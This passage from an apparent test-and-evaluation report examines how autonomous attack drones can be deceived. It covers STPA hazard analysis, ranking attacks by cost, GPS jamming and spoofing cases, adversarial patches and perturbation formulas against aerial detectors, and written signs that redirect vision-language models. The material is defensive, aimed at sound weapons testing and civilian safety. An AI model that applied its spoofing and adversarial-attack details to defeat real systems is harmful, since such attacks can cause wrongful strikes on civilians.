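2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The crew instructs the drone's computer, and the computer steers the drone. The camera, the navigation receiver and the battery gauge report to the computer, which sends some of this information to the crew.
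3. They look for unsafe control actions. A command can be dangerous if the computer withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Withholding the dive lets the tank escape, while ordering it over the village kills people. If the order comes late, the tank may have reached a crowded crossroads. If the dive continues after the camera has lost the tank, the drone will hit whatever is there.
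4. They work out loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could occur. The computer might order a dive over the village because a wrong position has also misled the boundary check.

Analysts can find that last scenario without thinking of spoofing. Either a false signal or a broken receiver could produce it, and a second, independent source of position would help against both.

The method can also expose hazards that arise when every part works as designed. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives the example of an automated aircraft coming in to land with little fuel. The software infers from the way the aircraft slips sideways at altitude that the crosswind is too strong, and it aborts the landing. The remote operator has heard that the wind on the ground is fine, expects a landing, and does not force the aircraft to land in time.

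The main case is a real flight in July 2023, when a US Air Force test squadron flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of a neural network. Engineers had trained the network in simulation by deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward. A separate programme had developed the aircraft. The flight computer cut back any command from the network that exceeded a set limit, and disabled the network if the aircraft broke its speed or altitude limits. A remote pilot could also switch the network off.

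The team applied STPA after the usual airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight. Training and analysis took eleven days over three sessions. The analysts treated the AI as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protections could handle it.

They found several gaps. The limiter checked each command separately, so it would have allowed commands that were dangerous in combination, as well as a series that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. Testers could not test the automatic cut-off without taking the aircraft to its real limits. The remote pilot could not tell directly whether the network was flying the aircraft, because the "autonomy mode" signal did not always mean that it was. According to the original paper's abstract, which appears in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*,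 this confusion could have been catastrophic. A scripted manoeuvre meant to return control safely to the pilot also created new risks.

The Department of Defense guidebook reports that the team found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. That is a lot for an aircraft that had already passed its reviews. It doesn't show that STPA is better than other methods, because no second team spent eleven days analyzing the same aircraft with a different one. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he may be inclined to favor the method. Bowers and Thomas call some of the remedies "band-aids" because the design was already fixed, and they recommend doing the analysis during design.

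Nobody played an enemy in this case, but the black-box assumption is still valuable for security. If the protections work no matter what the network commands, they also work when an enemy has deceived the network by a method nobody foresaw. This reasoning fails if the enemy can also deceive the protections, as with the drone's boundary check.

According to the guidebook, STPA's results are qualitative, and their quality can vary widely with the analysts' skill in the method and knowledge of the system. A team without anyone who has hidden from a drone may not consider that people could hide in boxes. Analysts can add probabilities and severities, but STPA doesn't directly produce them, so a programme with fifty issues and money for ten tests still has to decide which tests to run.

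### Ranking attacks by cost

A weapon that resists the most sophisticated attackers may still be vulnerable to less sophisticated ones who use a different entry point. Protecting the drone's software from an intelligence service, for example, does not keep the drone from attacking a plywood tank. Ranking attacks by technical sophistication, with the intelligence service at the top and the tank crew at the bottom, is therefore reasonable only when the attacks differ just in strength. A receiver that works near a powerful jammer, for instance, should also work near a weak one of the same kind.

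A more useful ranking compares what an attack costs the enemy with what the defender can expect to lose. The expected loss is the probability that the attack works multiplied by the value of what it destroys or wastes. Dividing that by the attacker's cost gives a ratio:

ratio = (probability × value lost) ÷ attacker's cost

Take an invented example in which a 500-dollar decoy draws a 30,000-dollar munition 40 percent of the time. The expected loss is 0.4 × 30,000, or 12,000 dollars, which is 24 times the decoy's cost. Changing one or two of the numbers shows what the result depends on:

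| Invented case | Decoy | Munition | Chance of success | Expected loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $500 | $30,000 | 40% | $12,000 | 24 |
| Drone recognises decoys better | $500 | $30,000 | 10% | $3,000 | 6 |
| Enemy needs a better decoy | $5,000 | $30,000 | 40% | $12,000 | 2.4 |
| Cheaper munition | $500 | $2,000 | 40% | $800 | 1.6 |
| Cheaper munition, better recognition | $500 | $2,000 | 10% | $200 | 0.4 |

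Cutting the decoy's success rate from 40 to 10 percent would be hard, and the enemy would still destroy six dollars' worth of munitions for every dollar spent on decoys. The enemy breaks even if one decoy in 60 works against the 30,000-dollar munition, but needs one in four to work against the 2,000-dollar munition. A programme may therefore gain more from a cheaper drone than from a better recognition model, provided the cheaper drone can still destroy a tank.

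The probability is usually the least certain of these numbers, and only trials with realistic decoys can measure it. It also needs a precise definition. In the starting case, the enemy uses up a decoy on every attempt. If the enemy can reuse decoys that fail to attract a munition, it spends only 500 dollars for each munition wasted, and the ratio rises from 24 to 60.

A ratio also doesn't show the size of a loss. Suppose, in another invented example, that an intelligence service spends 5 million dollars trying to sabotage the software of 1,000 drones worth 30,000 dollars each, with a 10 percent chance of disabling them all. The expected loss is 3 million dollars, so the ratio of loss to attack cost is only 0.6, compared with 24 for the decoy. But it would take 250 decoys to cause the same expected loss, and sabotage could disable the whole fleet on the first morning of a war. The ranking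 should show the total expected loss beside the ratio and mark any attack that could cause a common-mode failure.

Some losses do not belong in the calculation. If the enemy puts the decoy next to an occupied house, the price of the munition is the least important part of the result. A team could assign a sum of money to each civilian death, but the ranking would then depend mostly on the sum it picked. It is easier to defend a separate rule that the team tests any attack that could plausibly lead to an unintended engagement, whatever its ratio, because an attacker who wants an incident may be willing to spend a million dollars to cause one.

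When a drone destroys a plywood decoy, the attacker loses more than the price of the munition, because the real tank survives and can keep firing. The ranking covers only attacks that somebody has written down, so part of the test budget has to go to looking for others.

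## Testing navigation and radio links against jamming and spoofing

Jamming would rank near the top of the list for the imagined drone, because the satellite signals it navigates by are very weak when they reach it. Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and at ground level their signals are fainter than the receiver's own electrical noise. The receiver can detect them only because it has a copy of the code each satellite transmits. A jammer 10 kilometres away is 2,000 times closer than a satellite. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so if both transmit at the same power, the jammer's signal arrives about 4 million times stronger.

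Spoofing takes more skill than jamming, since the false signals have to imitate several satellites at once and agree with one another. But civilian GPS codes are public so that anyone can build a receiver, and ordinary civilian signals carry no proof of who sent them. Military receivers can use encrypted codes, which an enemy can jam but can't easily imitate.

The crew's radio link is harder to jam than GPS because the crew's transmitter is fifteen kilometres from the drone, while GPS satellites are 20,000 kilometres away. However, an enemy in the search area will usually be closer to the drone than the crew is.

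### Other ways to find a position

Inertial sensors measure the drone's acceleration and rotation, and its computer adds up these measurements to estimate how far it has moved since its last known position. They need no outside signal, so a jammer has no effect on them. Their weakness is that small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount *b*, the position error after *t* seconds is:

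error = ½ × b × t²

Suppose a drone takes ten minutes to reach its search area, and jamming forces it to estimate its position from its motion sensors. If they measure acceleration with a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the estimate would be wrong by 18 metres after one minute and by 1,800 metres after ten. Errors in measuring rotation would add to this. Better sensors drift less but cost more. A drone that copes with one minute of jamming near the target may therefore get lost if the jamming starts at launch.

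A camera can limit the drift by matching the ground below with stored images. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, writes that this works best for aircraft at high altitude, which can compare their view with plentiful satellite imagery. Small drones near the ground have no equivalent reference. The method is also less reliable in poor visibility and in places that change quickly, such as a village under shelling. Steckler adds that the best systems combine several kinds of sensor, but that small, expendable drones can't support the extra weight, power and computing.

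Authenticated signals carry a digital signature or an unpredictable pattern that a spoofer can't produce in advance. They help a receiver reject counterfeit signals but don't protect it against jamming. Long gaps between checks can also weaken the protection against spoofing. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes proposals for civilian GPS that would have left five minutes between checks of each signal, enough time for the paper's hypothetical drone to fly 7.5 kilometres.

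A receiver can also look for signs of spoofing. The simplest method is to measure the total incoming radio power, which rises sharply during jamming. According to Shepard and colleagues, this method will typically miss a false signal only slightly stronger than the real one. The receiver can also check for distortions in the signal, but ordinary reflections can cause similar distortions, especially when the receiver is moving.

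### The 2012 demonstration at White Sands

Shepard and his colleagues at the University of Texas built a spoofer, and on 19 June 2012 they tested it on a flying drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The drone was an unmodified Hornet Mini, a type of small uncrewed helicopter that police forces used. It weighed about ten pounds, and its autopilot combined civilian GPS with an altimeter, a magnetic compass and inertial sensors.

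The drone hovered about 60 feet above a sandy basin while the team transmitted false signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. These signals closely matched the real ones at first, so the receiver switched to them without an obvious jump in its reported position. The team then made that position drift, and the autopilot flew the drone the opposite way to correct the false error. In the last three captures, the false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so it descended until a safety pilot took over.

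The descents are the most useful result for a tester. The Hornet Mini ignored the height reported by GPS and measured its height only with the altimeter, which the spoofer could not affect. But its software also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, and spoofing that speed was enough to bring the drone down. The flight test revealed an attack that a reviewer might have ruled out after seeing a diagram that listed the altimeter as the source of height.

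The team claimed only short-term control. Causing a crash was much easier than steering a captured drone precisely, which would have required knowing its true position to within metres at every moment and predicting how its autopilot would react. The demonstration used a hovering civilian drone and civilian signals, so it does not show that anyone could have captured a military drone the same way.

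Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012) reported that the team spent less than $1,000 on the device. Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a sophisticated spoofer from scratch, given a year of dedicated work. A threat model that recorded only the price of the parts would therefore badly understate the resources needed to build the first spoofer, though perhaps not those needed for later copies. Shepard and colleagues also warned that an off-the-shelf signal simulator could disrupt a commercial drone's navigation, though less smoothly.

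### The captured RQ-170

Interest in drone spoofing grew after December 2011, when Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone with little damage. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's control links, which made it fly home on autopilot, and had then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran. Shepard and colleagues called this claim "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Neither the CIA, which operated the drone, nor the Defense Department had explained the capture when the university's research group, WNCG, published *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*. The little public information available is also consistent with a malfunction.

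Some experts suggested the story could be true if the drone switched to civilian GPS whenever it lost the military signals. An enemy could then have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civilian ones. There is no public evidence that the RQ-170 worked this way. Testers should still check any new weapon for the same flaw, because it would let an enemy use simple jamming to remove the weapon's best protection against spoofing.

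### Measurements from Ukraine

The best combat measurements are of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer to coordinates its gunners have chosen. Ukrainian reports covered nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, according to Kyiv Post, summarising the New York Times. In January 2023, 55 percent hit their targets. The rate fell over several months to less than 10 percent, and Ukraine abandoned the shells that year, according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal.

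According to TURDEF, a defence news site, the Ukrainian assessment relied on direct visual observation and identified GPS jamming as the cause. Combat offers no controlled comparison, so worn gun barrels, harder targets or wrong coordinates could explain some of the misses, but they are unlikely to explain most of such a steep fall. The Ukrainian reports also covered the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb. The Japan Times (2024), which carried the New York Times report, reported that American-made guided weapons performed well when they first arrived and lost effectiveness as Russian forces adapted, which also fits jamming. A test against the jamming of January 2023 would have been accurate at the time but out of date by the summer.

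Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, a summary of research by the think tank RUSI, reports that electronic warfare still plays a significant role against GMLRS, a guided rocket that combines satellite and inertial navigation. Listing a backup navigation system in a weapon's specifications therefore doesn't prove that the weapon resists jamming. None of these three weapons is autonomous, since people choose the coordinates, but they provide evidence about navigation under jamming. An autonomous weapon with the same kind of receiver could lose its position in the same way, and it may then look for a target in the wrong place, where a shell would only land.

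The evidence on drones is less precise. *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calculated that 84.1 percent of the missiles and long-range drones that Russia launched between September 2022 and October 2024 were shot down or went missing. That figure combines losses to interceptors and jamming, so it gives no separate rate for either. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, though their precision remained low. Some of that gain may come from helping unskilled pilots rather than resisting jamming. The drones were at most partly autonomous. Terminal guidance, a common feature, keeps a drone flying towards a target its pilot has selected if the link fails.

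*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) includes an account from a Ukrainian officer, call sign "Secret", of how his unit exploits what drones do when they lose contact. Some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. By switching its jammer on and off, the unit can keep such a drone flying back and forth until it runs out of fuel. For a time the unit also sent drones a false command to reconnect to their operators. The drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. This is one officer's account, with no count of successes and failures, but it describes a case that testers could easily miss. A drone might pass tests with the jammer off and with it on, and still be useless against a jammer that switches between the two.

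Both sides are also moving to drones that are harder to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones, which pilots control through a long cable, now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. These drones need no radio link, and autonomous drones can also do without a pilot. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needed at least one pilot. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July, which Ukrainian investigators consider autonomous, may be an exception. According to *Blitzkrieg*, elmerdata's blog post about the New York Times investigation, it had no radio antennas, so there was no control link to jam.

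In Kyiv, jamming works against some attack drones and not others. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said on 2 December that electronic defences over the city stop Shahed drones from using GPS or radio control. He said those with autonomous guidance get through and now hit the city practically "at random", as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. That day's attack killed at least nine people. Beskrestnov did not say whether these drones select targets or only navigate without outside signals, so they may not all be autonomous weapons in the strict sense. Either way, counting only the drones that jamming kept from their intended targets would leave out the people they hit instead.

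### Onboard and remote computing

A drone that makes its decisions on board needs no link, but it has to carry its own computer. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from GovAI, a research institute where Steckler also works, examines how this limits what the drone can do. General-purpose AI models can handle a wider range of situations than the narrow recognition models on today's drones. The most capable ones are too large to run on a small drone, which would have to reach them over a link that an enemy can jam or exploit. Smaller models can run on board but are less capable.

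GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best will need at least one to three years to fit on most drones, if current trends continue. The estimate covers only whether a drone can physically carry such a model. The model would also have to be fast and reliable enough for combat, and GovAI found that the larger models are still too slow for many drone tasks.

Measurements support the concern about speed. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), the fastest generative model on a drone-class computer took about four seconds per decision, and another took about seventeen. A drone flying at 25 metres per second would travel about 100 metres in four seconds and 425 in seventeen. Such a delay could be acceptable when the drone is choosing which valley to search, but not when a lorry drives between it and a tank. In the simulations of *Stress-Query and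 Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a navigation model succeeded every time when it ran on remote computers. On limited hardware like that a drone might carry, the same model ran short of memory and took an average of 31.4 seconds to respond, and the delays left the drone hovering in loops and drifting.

Remote computing can also be slow. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) compared models that advised a drone on emergency landings. One remote model took 3.8 seconds on average and another took 25.8, while a model on a nearby computer took 8.6. Newer models may be faster. Even so, an enemy may not need to block the link completely, because interference that forces the drone to resend its images could delay an answer until it no longer fits the scene.

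GovAI expects militaries to combine the two approaches. A drone might use a large remote model while the link works and a small onboard one when the link fails. An enemy who has found a decoy that fools only the small model could jam the link to force the drone to use that model, then show it the decoy. Testers should therefore try every deception against the onboard model alone, even if the designers expect the drone to use it rarely.

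### Designing the test

A sound test begins with flights without interference, over the same ground and against the same targets as the later flights with jamming and spoofing. Without this baseline, testers can't tell whether the drone missed because of the jamming or because it often misses anyway. The baseline also shows how often the spoofing alarm goes off falsely, which matters if each alarm ends a mission.

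The team then increases the interference in steps, on one channel at a time, until the drone fails, to see whether performance declines gradually or collapses at a certain point. The Department of Defense survivability manual requires reports on electronic attack to include the jam-to-signal ratio, which compares the strength of the interference with the strength of the wanted signal at the receiver, and the time the attack takes to cause harm. Reports must also state how quickly the right protection starts working and how the system performs before and after it does. A ratio is more useful than a description such as "resistant to jamming" because, if the enemy buys a stronger jammer, analysts can use the ratio to recalculate the distance at which the jammer becomes dangerous.

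Position error is the distance between the drone's actual position and the position its computer calculates. Measuring it requires a separate tracking system that the interference doesn't affect. Time to detection matters because, under spoofing, the error keeps growing until the drone or its crew detects the attack. If false signals shift the reported position by 2 metres every second, the error reaches 20 metres after ten seconds and 600 metres after five minutes.

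An invented set of results for the imagined drone, with 40 flights under each condition, shows why the team needs several measures:

| Condition | Typical position error | Typical time to detection | Hit the right target | Did not attack | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 4 m | – | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Weak GPS jamming | 15 m | 2 seconds | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Strong GPS jamming | 400 m | 1 second | 11 | 29 | 0 |
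| Slow GPS spoofing | 600 m | 5 minutes | 18 | 19 | 3 |

The drone hit the fewest correct targets under strong jamming, but it detected the jamming almost at once and attacked nothing it shouldn't have. Under spoofing it hit more of the right targets but also made three wrong engagements, which could mean three strikes on a village. A programme that counted only hits might spend its money on a better antenna, which might do little to prevent those wrong engagements.

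Testers next combine attacks, because a backup that works against each attack separately may fail against two together. For example, jamming GPS forces the drone to rely on its camera, which smoke can then blind. The order also matters. In the theory about the RQ-170, spoofing works only after jamming has removed the military signal. Testers can't try every combination. Five kinds of interference, each absent, weak or strong, make 243 combinations even if the order is fixed, and flying each ten times would take 2,430 flights. It makes more sense to trace which backup takes over when each signal fails and then attack that backup.

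Some flights should use a jammer that switches on and off, and some should last as long as a real mission so that inertial drift has time to build up. On other flights, the team should test whether the drone would comply with the HALO Act's lost-link rule. After stopping each attack, the team should check whether the drone recovers its true position or keeps using a false one. The Department of Defense manual requires reports to cover recovery time and whether the attack also affected backup systems.

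### Limits of ranges and simulations

Open-air jamming is difficult to arrange because radio waves travel beyond the test range. The survivability manual warns that airborne GPS jamming can degrade the navigation of nearby commercial airliners. Testers may have to limit the jammer's power, frequencies and hours of use, which can make the jamming weaker than an enemy's. The manual requires test plans to describe such restrictions, so readers of the results should check whether the drone resisted a realistic jammer or only the strongest one the range allowed.

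American ranges also lack equipment. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, in the annual review for 2025, called for a larger number and variety of GPS, radar and data-link jammers to represent a modern enemy. It also asked for places where several uncrewed systems can operate safely on assigned radio frequencies, and for mobile instruments that record which signals are present during a test. Without such records, a team may not know whether a drone withstood the jamming or flew through a gap in it.

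Testers can avoid interfering with airliners by working indoors. They can feed false signals into the receiver through a cable, at any strength, but this bypasses the antenna, whose reception changes as the drone banks. Tests in a shielded chamber include the antenna, but the chamber is too small for a ten-minute flight. A computer simulation can run thousands of flights overnight, but only with the jammers, terrain and signal reflections that its programmers have modelled. A simulation would have reproduced the drone's descent at White Sands only if it had included how GPS speed affected the drone's estimate of its height.

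Simulated threats also go out of date. DOT&E reported that leading adversaries develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops detailed, validated models of them. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. DOT&E also called for simulations that can represent attacks in sequence, which a team would need in order to study jamming followed by spoofing.

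Simulation is best for searching through many combinations, and cable and chamber tests can then check the worst cases on real hardware. The team should use its few open-air flights to test predictions written down in advance. If the simulation predicts an error of 50 metres under a certain level of jamming and the drone is 500 metres off, the team has reason to doubt the thousands of successful simulated flights as well.

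## Testing sensors and target recognition against physical deception

A drone can calculate its position exactly and still attack a plywood tank. An enemy can deceive it by hiding a real target, presenting a false one, blinding a sensor, or altering an object so that the recognition model mislabels it.

Hiding is often the cheapest trick. A tarpaulin or a barn may be enough to hide a tank, as a cardboard box was enough to hide the Marines. The drone then misses a real target, rather than attacking a false one as it would with a decoy. Smoke, glare or a bright light can blind a camera. Software can detect this more easily than the other tricks, since a blank white image differs from a normal one, but the drone must then rely on its fallback behaviour. An altered tank stays in plain view, and a person would recognise it in the same picture, but the model classifies it as a lorry or fails to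 detect it.

Armies already use several of these methods. Ukraine has used wooden copies of rocket launchers to draw Russian missiles. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) reports that Houthi forces in the Red Sea have attacked merchant ships with explosive boats, including fishing boats, and that some carried dummies that could make them look crewed. It is harder to establish how cost-effective decoys are, because the side that builds them has a reason to exaggerate how many missiles they attract and the side that fires the missiles has a reason to say nothing.

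### How small changes mislead a model

During training, software measures a model's error and adjusts the model to reduce it. An attacker with a copy of the model can run the same calculation the other way, leaving the model alone and adjusting the image to increase the error. The basic formula, which Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, used against the camera software of an uncrewed boat, is:

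altered image = original image + ε × sign(∇J)

*J* is the model's error. The sign function reduces its gradient, ∇J, to +1 for each pixel where a brighter value would raise the error and −1 where it would lower it. The attacker then changes each pixel in the direction that raises the error, by an amount, ε, small enough that a person may not notice. Attackers often take several smaller steps instead, and Walter and colleagues took ten.

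A simplified example shows why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. Suppose a model scores an image for "tank" by adding up a million pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of plus or minus 0.001. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01. Real models are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in a similar way.

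Tests in bad weather are a poor substitute for tests against an enemy. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) ranked models that find objects in aerial images. YOLOv5 came first in simulated fog, rain and snow, but a different model came first against each of four adversarial attacks, and none of the four was YOLOv5. A programme that chose its model based on weather results, or on one attack, could easily choose the wrong one.

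The attacker's knowledge of the model also matters, and an enemy who has captured a drone may have the exact model. Reifschneider digitally added adversarial patterns to the hulls of hostile boats in photographs. The patterns hid 18 to 29 percent of the boats the detector had previously found when the attacker had that detector or a closely related one, but only 5 to 8 percent when the attacker's detector had a different design. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 images, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two ranges is plausible.

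Hiding a boat was also much easier than giving it a chosen false identity. In 420 attempts, no pattern made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless.

### What still works outdoors

The formula assumes that the attacker controls every pixel. Outdoors, an attacker can change only an object, and the resulting image also depends on the distance, angle and light. Mei and colleagues explain that faint changes spread over a whole picture usually fail because the camera does not pick them up. Researchers therefore use patches, printed patterns that can be as bold as the attacker likes but cover only a small area.

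A camera captures less of a patch's detail from farther away. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed a two-metre decal for vehicle roofs, with 256 cells of colour along each side. At the image resolution they used, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so about 36 pixels spanned the decal and each pixel blended together roughly seven cells in each direction. In simulation, with the camera almost directly overhead, the decal fooled one model 69 percent of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, but 4 percent of the time from 50 to 63 metres.

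Across all heights, success also fell as the camera tilted, from 29 percent when it pointed nearly straight down to zero when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical. The time of day made less difference, with success between 11 and 17 percent. When Shrestha and colleagues restricted the design to colours their printer could reproduce, the decal became weaker against some models and stronger against others.

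Their results also give a reason to distrust striking pictures of successful attacks. On a set of 24 images, a printable pattern tailored to each image fooled the model every time. A single printable pattern designed for all vehicles fooled it in 42 percent of those images and in 13 percent of the full test set. The 13 percent figure is the most relevant to a tank crew, because they cannot print a new pattern for every frame of a drone's approach.

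Field trials have produced conflicting results. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which a drone filmed a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from about 120 metres up. The researchers placed printed patches on the Jeep's roof and along its route, then ran the footage through four versions of a detector. They found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. Yet a patch worked when they pasted it digitally into a desert image, and printed patches worked moderately well in close-up phone photographs, so printing alone does not explain the failure. The most likely cause is scale. In one digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its size removed its effect completely.

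*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports more success against cameras at lower heights. The researchers put printed patterns on and around three cars and photographed them from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's average confidence that a car was present fell by between 25 and 80 percent, depending on the car, the light and where the pattern was. But the researchers had complete knowledge of the detector, and they had designed each pattern using photographs of the same street or car park. An enemy defending its own base with the help of a captured drone might meet both conditions, but a tank crew on the move probably could not.

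The same trial shows how digital tests can mislead. In the digital test, strips laid around a car reduced the detector's confidence by 81 percent, and a patch on the car's roof reduced it by 71 percent. Outdoors in sunlight, on a parked white car, the roof patch reduced it by 72 percent and the strips by only 25 percent. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that the strips become less effective when they are slightly misplaced or the view changes, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. Their paper reuses the 2021 field measurements, so it is not a second trial.

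In the most recent aerial test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on die-cast model cars and recorded no successes in 21 comparisons. The test was too small to rule out the 12.1 percent success rate found in simulation, because even a true rate of 13.3 percent would produce 21 failures in a row about one time in 20.

Patterned clothing has done much better against software that detects people. In *AdvTiles* (2026), volunteers in printed clothing evaded detection more than 90 percent of the time from most directions, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This result does not contradict the desert trial, because clothing covers a person on all sides and the volunteers were pedestrians, not vehicles seen from the air. But it means that a poor result with roof patches is no reason to drop adversarial patterns from a test plan.

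To make these trials easier to interpret, the team needs a baseline without deception, as in the jamming tests, and it must cover every viewing angle. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that, in simulated images of an ordinary vehicle, one detector scored 98 out of 100 at ground level but only 45 when the camera was 60 degrees above the horizon.

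The team should also test a plain object of the same size as the patch. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, an adversarial roof patch cut a detector's accuracy score from 56 to 6, but a random pattern alone cut it to 20. Shrestha and colleagues found that a plain grey square fooled one model 8 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for their designed decal. Much of the apparent success of these attacks therefore has nothing to do with clever design. Weapons testers should worry more about the grey square than the decal, because any soldier can make a grey square.

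### Written signs

Some newer models, called vision-language models, take in images and text together, so they can follow instructions such as "search the valley north of the bridge". They can also read words in the scene and treat them as instructions, including words that an enemy has put there. The narrow recognition models on most of today's drones do not have this weakness, but it will matter more as general-purpose models become small enough for drones to carry.

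*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) demonstrates the problem with edited street scenes. A user told a driving model to go straight ahead, but it turned right because a roadside advertisement contained the words "turn right". The mistake was prevented by a protective layer that judged whether the text was relevant. The study also reproduces an earlier attack on a drone choosing a rooftop for an emergency landing without hitting people. These individual cases show that such failures are possible, but not how often they would happen.

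A programme could try to counter misleading signs by training a drone to disregard all writing, but the drone would then also disregard a warning outside a hospital or the word "children" painted beside a shelter. In the study, the unprotected model made this kind of error when it ignored a "Road Closed" sign and drove on. Testers need to include both misleading and genuine signs, and to count ignoring a genuine warning as a failure.

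### When a fooled model changes the mission

Most of these experiments count the images in which a model made a mistake, but a commander cares whether the drone attacked the right thing. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving cars and found that they generally lacked tests of the complete system. They then simulated attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the model often contradicted those for the car. A car that misses a distant sign may still detect it in time to stop, and tracking software can compensate for errors in a few images.

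The design of the drone determines how much a given error rate matters. Suppose a disguise makes the model miss a tank in 80 percent of images, and the drone takes 50 images during its approach. If the errors are independent and a single detection triggers an attack, the chance of missing the tank in every image is 0.8 to the power of 50, or about 1 in 70,000, so the disguise is almost useless. But suppose the designers, to avoid false alarms, made the drone wait until it had detected the tank in at least eight images out of ten. The chance of meeting that condition in any of five separate groups of ten is about 1 in 2,600, so the same disguise almost always protects the tank.

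Errors will rarely be independent from one image to the next. A tarpaulin that hides a tank in one image will probably hide it in the next. Testers therefore cannot calculate the result of a mission from an error rate for single images, and have to record whole approaches to the target.

The timing of an error matters too. The simulated decal was most effective from below 30 metres, and a drone diving at 25 metres per second covers that distance in just over a second. If the drone commits to its target at 200 metres, a decal that works only in the last second makes no difference. If the drone keeps checking until impact and aborts when the model loses the target, the decal could save the tank. The same check might also save civilians in a misidentified lorry, so removing it to defeat decals could put them at risk.

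Tests of complete drones can also reveal failures that single images would not. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on drones that automatically follow a target. An umbrella with an adversarial pattern caused them to fly close enough to be captured or to crash. The experiments included commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir and were closed-loop, meaning that the drone's movements changed what its camera recorded next. A fixed set of photographs cannot reproduce that feedback.

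Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level failure as behaviour that departs from the system's functional or safety requirements. By that definition, testers can judge whether the drone failed only if its written requirements state what it should do when it meets a decoy or loses sight of a tank.

### Combining cameras, radar and infrared

A camera records reflected light, an infrared camera records heat, and radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes. A painted board may look like a tank to the camera, but it has no warm engine and it reflects radar differently from armour. Fog that blocks the camera has much less effect on most radar.

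The benefit depends on how the software combines the sensors. In an invented example, a trick fools the camera 30 percent of the time and the radar 20 percent of the time, and fooling one does not make it easier to fool the other:

| Outcome | Drone attacks if either sensor detects a tank | Drone attacks only if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a hidden tank | 6% | 44% |
| Attacks a decoy | 44% | 6% |

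A second sensor therefore makes the drone harder to deceive in one way but easier in another. If both sensors must agree, the drone rarely attacks a decoy, but the enemy can protect a real tank by defeating whichever sensor is easier to fool. If detection by either sensor is enough, a real tank is harder to hide, but a decoy has to fool only one sensor.

Walter and colleagues tested a form of cross-checking with data from an uncrewed boat off Plymouth in England. Their software compared camera images, radar, and the identification signals that ships broadcast. It raised its confidence in an object when the sources agreed on its position and size, and lowered it when they did not. The error scores below measure how far the software's confidence was from the truth, with zero as the best possible result:

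| Attack | Without cross-checking | With cross-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch in the camera image | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| One false contact | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Small changes across the image | 0.50 | 0.32 |

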